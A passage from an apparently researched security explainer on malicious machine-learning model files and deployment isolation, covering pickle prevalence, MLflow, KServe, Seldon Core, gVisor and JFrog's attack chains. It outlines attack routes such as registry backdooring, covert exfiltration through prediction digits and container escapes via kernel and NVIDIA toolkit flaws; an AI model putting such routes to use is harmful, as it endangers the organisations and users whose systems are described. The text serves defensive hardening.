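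MLflow has changed its default for saving models but not for loading them. It used to save scikit-learn models with cloudpickle by default, and its more recent source code uses skops. One page of MLflow's documentation still gives cloudpickle as the default for models saved automatically during training, so teams that rely on this feature should check which format it uses. According to Releasebot's copy of the release notes, version 3.17.0 preserved "backward-compatible serialization defaults for Databricks", which suggests that the older format remains the default there.

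Saving models in skops by default will gradually reduce the number of pickled models that honest users produce. An attacker can still choose pickle, and a prediction server with the default settings will still open the file. But once nearly all of an organisation's models are in skops or another restricted format, its administrator can set the code-execution switch to `false` without breaking much, provided nothing depends on the PyFunc route.

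### How many models still use pickle

Kellas and colleagues found that 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month contained a pickled model in March 2025. Of the 100 most downloaded models, 29 were available only in pickle format.

*PickleFuzzer* (2026) reports that monthly downloads from repositories containing pickle rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion in the two years to March 2025. The 2.1 billion figure overstates the use of pickle, because about 1.7 billion of those downloads were from repositories that also offered Safetensors, the format that holds only numbers, and the counts don't show which file people used. Repositories with only pickle accounted for more than 400 million.

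Pickle appears to be much less common among newer models. *DITTO* (2026) found pickled models in 929 (9.3%) of the popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The paper concludes that pickle "remains prevalent", which is fair given the format's well-known weakness. But the share is about a fifth of what Kellas and colleagues found among popular repositories of all ages. The comparison is rough because the two studies identified pickled files in slightly different ways, but such a large difference suggests that most developers of popular new models have stopped using pickle.

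Existing files change more slowly. Hugging Face has a tool that converts a pickled model to Safetensors and proposes the result to the model's owner. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) found that owners had not accepted 83.5% of these proposals. Owners who do accept often keep the pickled version for people with older software.

Most pickled models would still load under PyTorch's restricted mode. Kellas and colleagues compared the functions used by models in 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories with the functions that PyTorch permits. In 219 repositories (15.4%), at least one model used a function that isn't permitted. Those repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month, so the restriction would affect many people. But only 36 functions caused all the refusals, and many came from well-known libraries such as NumPy and Transformers.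 If developers reviewed those functions and permitted the harmless ones, the restricted mode could accept more models.

PickleBall, built by Kellas and colleagues, does something similar automatically. It analyses the source code of the library that produced a model, identifies the functions a legitimate model from that library would need, and blocks everything else during loading. In a test with 252 harmless models and 84 malicious ones, it blocked every malicious model and loaded 79.8% of the harmless ones. An attacker could still try to build an attack from the permitted functions, much as the attackers of H2O's binary models combined ordinary Java classes.

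## What deployment isolation contains

An administrator who has to allow custom models or users' training scripts can assume that some of that code will eventually be hostile, and limit what it can reach. *Isolation* means running code with access to few files, credentials, networks and other workloads. A malicious taxi-fare model can still run its code, but isolation can stop that code from reading the payments team's data or altering other models.

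### What each layer stops

A separate process is the weakest layer. The operating system gives each process its own memory, so a model that crashes doesn't crash the main program. But a process normally has all the permissions of the user who started it. *Security and process isolation*, from the documentation of Windmill, a general tool for running scripts, lists what a script could do without further protection: take passwords from the memory of the process that started it, interfere with other jobs, open files outside its own directory and connect to any network. Windmill leaves job isolation off by default. The separate Python environments that MLflow builds for models have much the same weakness.

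A container separates a program from the rest of the machine more fully, but the protection depends on what the operator shares with it. dstack is a tool for running machine-learning jobs on rented or company machines, and dstack's *Tenant isolation* warns that users and their containers may still have broad access to the underlying machines. While connected to a running job, a dstack user can bypass the container by logging in to the host machine directly, unless an administrator has turned this off.

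A *read-only file system* stops hostile code from changing the programs and models on disk, so the code can't replace scikit-learn with an altered copy or leave something behind for the next job. The code can still read every file in the container and change anything in its own process's memory, including a second model that the same server has already loaded. Most programs need somewhere to write temporary files, so operators often protect only part of the disk. For example, NVFlare, NVIDIA's tool for training a model across several organisations, gives each job a view of its workspace in which the start-up and local settings folders are read-only.

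Blocking outbound network connections has a larger effect. Code that can't open a connection can't download a cryptocurrency miner, send a model to the attacker or submit a job to an open Ray cluster nearby. DataRobot, a commercial platform, blocks connections on Kubernetes through its custom jobs configuration. One rule blocks all traffic to and from a user's job, and further rules allow connections to other services in the cluster and to the internet only if someone has configured public access. An administrator can stop DataRobot from creating these rules, but then has to install them manually.

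Some legitimate work needs network access. H2O.ai's *MLflow scorer framework builds* describes container images for serving MLflow models. The smallest, at about 250 MB, contains no machine-learning framework and installs the model's packages when it starts, so it would probably fail without a connection to a package source. The PyTorch image already includes the framework but is about 2.4 GB.

A prediction server also has to answer queries, so data can leave through its predictions even when every outbound connection is blocked. A malicious taxi-fare model could hide information in the last digits of its fares, and an attacker who is allowed to request predictions could read it. This is slow and requires someone outside the container to collect the predictions, but a firewall rule that allows predictions also lets the hidden information through.

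*Short-lived, narrow credentials* limit what hostile code can do with a password or token it finds. MLflow can create *presigned* links, which let anyone who has one download a single file from storage without logging in. According to MLflow's documentation, these links expire after 300 seconds by default. Ray's token, by contrast, never expires and gives access to the whole cluster.

MLflow 3.17.0 also introduced finer permissions. In MLflow's example, an administrator lets a role read experiments but denies it access to the *traces* inside them, which are detailed records of what an application did. Administrators can now set separate permissions for model versions too. The new rules can't grant access to a single run or trace, because each rule covers everything of its type in the places the user can already reach.

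Short-lived credentials don't help if the hostile code can request new ones. On a rented cloud machine, a program can often do this by contacting a local address, 169.254.169.254, which provides credentials for the cloud account. MLflow's AI Gateway, which forwards requests to language models, blocks requests to that address by default, but this doesn't restrict code that runs inside a model. An operator who removes every saved password from a container should also block the container's access to this address.

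### KServe and Seldon Core

JFrog compared KServe and Seldon Core, two systems that load models in containers. In both, the researchers could easily run code by uploading a malicious model. They then looked at what that code could access.

KServe put each model in its own *pod*, the unit in which Kubernetes runs one or more containers together. Running code in one pod did not by itself let JFrog's researchers reach other models or datasets, or move further into the organisation.

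In Seldon Core, where all the models shared one container, a hostile model could alter the others and copy them to an attacker's server. JFrog imagines a user asking an altered model for the best Python package for computer vision and getting the name of the attacker's remote-access program. Installing it would compromise the user's own machine, even though that machine never loaded a malicious model.

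Seldon's current product, Core 2, still works this way by default. Its documentation says it uses *multi-model serving* "by design", meaning that one server hosts several models. Seldon does this to reduce costs, and its *Multi-Model Serving* gives the example of several models sharing a GPU that would otherwise serve only one. MLServer, one of the two prediction servers Core 2 supports, can run multiple models "within the same process", according to Seldon. In that arrangement, file permissions inside the container would not protect the other models, because the hostile code could change them in memory.

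Core 2 also decides which models share a server. Seldon's *Scheduling* lists the main criteria:

- whether the server has the capabilities the model requires, such as support for its format
- whether it has enough copies running
- whether each copy has enough free memory
- whether it already hosts the model

None of these criteria depends on who wrote the model, so a stranger's model could end up on the same server as the payments team's fraud detector. An operator could probably use the first criterion to prevent this by creating a separate server with a capability called "untrusted" and making outside models require it. That would work only if the people who upload models couldn't change the requirement.

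KServe does not keep models separate in every configuration either. An early version of KServe's *ModelMesh Serving* describes an option, then in alpha, that places many models on shared servers. It supports Seldon's MLServer, among other servers. JFrog's good result therefore applies to the configuration it tested in 2024, and administrators need to check how many models each pod holds on any platform.

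### An illustration with 40 models

Suppose a company serves 40 models, with one running copy of each, and one model is hostile. Suppose also that code can't escape its container and that each separate pod holds credentials for only its own model.

| | All 40 on one shared server | 40 separate pods |
|---|---|---|
| Other models the hostile one can copy | 39 | 0 |
| Other models whose answers it can change | 39 | 0 |
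| Queries it can read | Those sent to all 40 models | Those sent to it |
| Approximate overhead | 0.5 processors, 0.5 GB of memory | 20 processors, 20 GB of memory |

*MULTIMODELSERVING GUIDE*, an old guide to KFServing (now KServe), puts the overhead of the helper containers in each pod at about half a processor and half a gigabyte of memory per running copy. Current figures may be different, but the total overhead will still grow with the number of pods. The difference is much larger with GPUs, because a company also needs more of them as it adds models if the models can't share.

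The zeros depend heavily on the assumption about credentials. If all 40 pods use one storage password that can overwrite any model, the hostile model can alter the other 39 in storage, and their pods will load the altered versions when they restart. The shared password would then be a single point of failure, even though the company paid for 40 pods.

If the 40 pods are spread evenly over five machines, code that breaks out of its container could also reach the seven other models on the same machine, and perhaps more if the machine holds credentials for the cluster.

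A company that can't run 40 pods could group models by who is allowed to upload them. With ten models on each of four servers, a hostile model would expose the nine others on its server, and the overhead would be about two processors and 2 GB. If all ten models on a server come from one team, that team's mistakes mostly affect itself. Outside models could go on a separate server.

### How code escapes from a container

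The *kernel* is the part of the operating system that controls memory, files and devices for every program. All ordinary containers on a machine share its kernel. If hostile code exploits a kernel flaw, it can gain full control of the machine and every container on it.

JFrog gives the example of CVE-2022-0185, a memory error in the part of the Linux kernel that handles file system settings. An attacker could include an exploit for it in a malicious model. A kernel flaw that lets a local user gain full rights is a container escape only if the hostile code can reach the faulty part of the kernel, although JFrog says every such flaw is one. Docker's default filter on requests to the kernel blocks a step that unprivileged code needed to exploit CVE-2022-0185. Kubernetes, which KServe and Seldon Core run on, did not apply such a filter by default, but an administrator can turn it on without changing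 any model.

Escapes can also come from the software that sets up a container. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit gives containers access to GPUs, so it is present on many machine-learning hosts. In July 2025, the cloud security firm Wiz disclosed CVE-2025-23266, a flaw in the toolkit that worked like this:

1. Someone starts a container from an image that the attacker has prepared.
2. While setting up the container, the toolkit runs a helper program on the host with full rights.
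3. The helper takes over some settings from the attacker's image. One of them tells it to load a library file that is also in the image.
4. The code in that library runs on the host, outside the container.

NVIDIA fixed the flaw with version 1.17.8 of the toolkit without removing containers' access to GPUs, so this was an implementation vulnerability. Because the attacker had to supply the container image, the flaw is most serious for services that let customers bring their own images. It is less serious for a prediction server where users upload only a model and the operator builds the image.

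A *virtual machine* has its own kernel, so code that exploits a flaw in that kernel gains control of the virtual machine but not of the host or its neighbours. To reach those, it would also need a flaw in the software that runs the virtual machines. Google's gVisor instead puts a second, smaller kernel between the container and the host's kernel, which then receives far fewer kinds of request. GPUs weaken this protection because gVisor has to pass some of a container's requests to the host's NVIDIA driver, so code in the container could still reach a flaw in that driver.

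The extra kernel slows programs down, though how much depends on what they do. *The True Cost of Containing* (Young et al., 2019) found that under gVisor, simple requests to the kernel took at least 2.2 times as long as normal, and opening a file took 216 times as long. gVisor has changed since then, so these figures are a better guide to which operations slow down most than to how slow they are today. A prediction server that opens its model once and then spends its time on arithmetic should slow down only a little, but a training job that opens a million small image files could become much slower.

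A separate kernel doesn't protect passwords in the container, close open network routes, or remove every risk of sharing a machine. dstack describes its protections as "best-effort". For the strongest isolation, it recommends putting users in separate projects that don't share hardware.

### MLflow's job containers

MLflow 3.18.0 applies several of these layers to *custom scorers*, Python functions that users write to check the output of a language-model application, such as whether each answer is at most 100 words long. Once a user registers a scorer with the MLflow server, the server can apply it automatically to new traces. Custom scorers pose the same problem as custom models, because the server has to arrange for someone else's code to run.

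MLflow's source code and the release announcement show how the server handles a scorer when the containers are on:

1. The server stores the scorer's source code as text and never runs it in its own process.
2. When there are traces to check, the server passes the text to a separate job runner.
3. The job runner starts a container that holds only the inputs for that job. The container has no network connection and no copy of the server's credentials, and its main file system is read-only.
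4. The scorer runs within limits on processor use, memory and time, and writes its result to a file.
5. MLflow validates the result and records it.

A hostile scorer looking for the server's cloud password would not find one in the container, and it would have no connection to send out anything it did find. The check on the result can reject a badly formed answer, but it can't detect a scorer that gives its author's application full marks every time.

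A container gets one processor and 1 GiB of memory by default. MLflow also caps each file a job writes at 64 MiB and the result at 8 MiB. It doesn't limit the total size of the output directory, which is on the host, and its documentation warns that a malicious scorer could fill the host's disk until the job times out. Administrators can reduce the harm by putting that directory on its own disk partition.

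The requirements rule out many installations. According to MLflow, the feature is experimental and needs an SQL database, a single copy of the server, and Docker running on the same machine. The same release introduced automatic scaling on Kubernetes, which adds copies of the server when demand rises, so a team would have to choose between the two features. The container image must already include the server's version of MLflow and every package the scorer uses, because the scorer can't download anything.

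Connecting the server to Docker protects it from scorers but also creates a risk. A program that can control Docker can usually take over the whole machine, for example by starting a container with access to all of the host's files. An attacker who takes over the server through some other bug would therefore gain more than they would without the Docker connection.

Administrators also have to turn on both custom scorers and the containers, which are off by default. If an administrator allows custom scorers but doesn't select Docker, MLflow runs the scorers it accepts on the server's own machine. If Docker is selected, MLflow refuses any custom scorer job that the containers don't support, so a failure can't silently cause the code to run outside a container. Version 3.18.0 also made the general route for submitting jobs available only to administrators, according to Releasebot's copy of the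 release notes.

The scheme works only if MLflow correctly identifies the server process. The normal start command leaves a marker that MLflow checks for, but some administrators start the server in other ways, which leave no marker. According to a comment in MLflow's source code, MLflow would have treated a server started this way as a user's program and run scorers inside it, so the developers added a second check. An ordinary bug in this detection would remove the isolation completely.

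User programs can run scorers directly. If a data scientist fetches a colleague's scorer from the server, MLflow rebuilds it by running its source code on the data scientist's machine, without a container. MLflow blocks this unless the user has turned on the setting that enables custom scorers, but the release announcement tells teams to turn that setting on in users' environments as well as on the server.

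MLflow has taken a similar approach with its assistant, whose commands normally run directly on the user's computer. An experimental setting opens the assistant to other computers, and MLflow then runs the commands in a Docker container if it finds Docker on the machine. Administrators can require the container, and requests then fail if Docker isn't available.

Models don't get this protection, because `mlflow models serve` still loads them in an ordinary process unless the operator sets up a container. Scorers are easier to isolate because each job receives its inputs, returns a small result and ends. A prediction server has to keep running and accepting connections, and it may handle queries from many users between restarts.

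### Where isolation breaks JFrog's attacks

JFrog describes two complete attacks on an organisation. The first, covered earlier, spreads from a data scientist's computer through the model registry.

| Step | Effect of isolation |
|---|---|
| 1. An attacker publishes a malicious model on Hugging Face. | None |
| 2. A data scientist loads the model, and its code runs. | The code still runs, but only inside a container if the data scientist loaded the model in one. |
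| 3. The code gets into the organisation's registry. | The attack stops here if the container has no connection to the registry. |
| 4. The code adds a backdoor to every stored model. | A narrow credential limits this to the models it can change, and a read-only one prevents it. |
| 5. Colleagues and servers load the latest versions and run the backdoor. | Each copy of the code stays in its container if those machines also isolate loading. |
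| 6. The code spreads from the newly infected machines. | The attack stops for the same reasons as in steps 3 and 4. |

Step 3 is the best place to stop the attack, because only one computer has been affected by then. Removing saved credentials without blocking the connection is not enough, since the code could still use a registry that requires no login or exploit a flaw in one that does. Databricks' protected storage would not stop step 4 if the code used a data scientist's valid credential.

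A prediction server can't be cut off from the registry entirely, because it has to get its models from somewhere, but the operator can separate downloading from loading. In KServe's ModelMesh, for instance, a helper container retrieves models from storage and another runs them. If only the helper has the storage credential, and that credential is read-only, a hostile model has no credential that would let it alter the registry.

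JFrog's second attack targets the prediction server. An attacker who already has some access to the organisation's network or cloud uploads a new model, which almost always takes fewer privileges than changing an existing one. When the server loads the model, the attacker's code takes over the container. The attacker then escapes the container through a known flaw or, on Seldon Core, attacks the other models from inside it. After either step, the attacker controls the prediction server and looks for ways into other systems.

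Isolation can limit what an attacker does after taking over the container, but it can't prevent the upload or the takeover. On Seldon Core, separate servers would protect the other models. On KServe, where the models were already separate, the attacker needs a working container escape, which the operator can make harder with kernel updates, a filter on requests to the kernel or a separate kernel. If the escape succeeds, blocked network routes and narrow credentials may still slow the attacker down, but they help much less because someone with full rights over a machine can change its firewall rules and collect the credentials of every container on it. Network rules enforced outside the machine would still apply.

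JFrog advises organisations to first turn off pipelines, model serving and the model registry if they don't use them, then to run the ones they need in separate containers and make sure that authentication is available and enabled.

### What isolation can't protect

Container isolation doesn't stop a malicious model from giving false answers. The taxi-fare model, for example, could quote half price to passengers who enter a particular street name. Using the Safetensors format doesn't prevent this either, because the trained weights themselves can produce the wrong fares. Detecting such tampering requires testing the model's predictions and keeping reliable records of who trained it and on what data.

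Isolation also does not protect the data a model needs as input. A fare model needs the start and end of each trip, so a malicious one can record where passengers live. Blocking network access makes that information harder to send out, but if one process answers queries from many customers, the model could store one passenger's address and reveal it in response to another customer's query. Running a separate copy for each customer prevents this but, like running separate pods, uses more computing resources.

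The largest gap is usually the data scientist's laptop. JFrog's first attack begins there, and a laptop often holds registry passwords, cloud keys and a Ray token and is connected to the internal network. Isolating the company's servers doesn't contain a model that someone loads in a local notebook. A container on the laptop helps only if the user doesn't share their home directory with it, but people often share it because their data and notebooks are there.

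A company can instead move loading to a remote machine that has no valuable credentials. The data scientist can then try an unknown model without loading it on the laptop. Some hosted platforms already run users' code this way. Databricks, for example, is testing a feature that lets teams supply their own container image for shared machines, where Python commands from notebooks run in sandbox containers.

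If the remote job returns its results as a pickled Python object, the hostile model can run code again when the laptop unpickles the object, this time on the machine where the passwords are saved. Plain numbers, or text that the notebook displays without interpreting it as HTML, don't create this problem.
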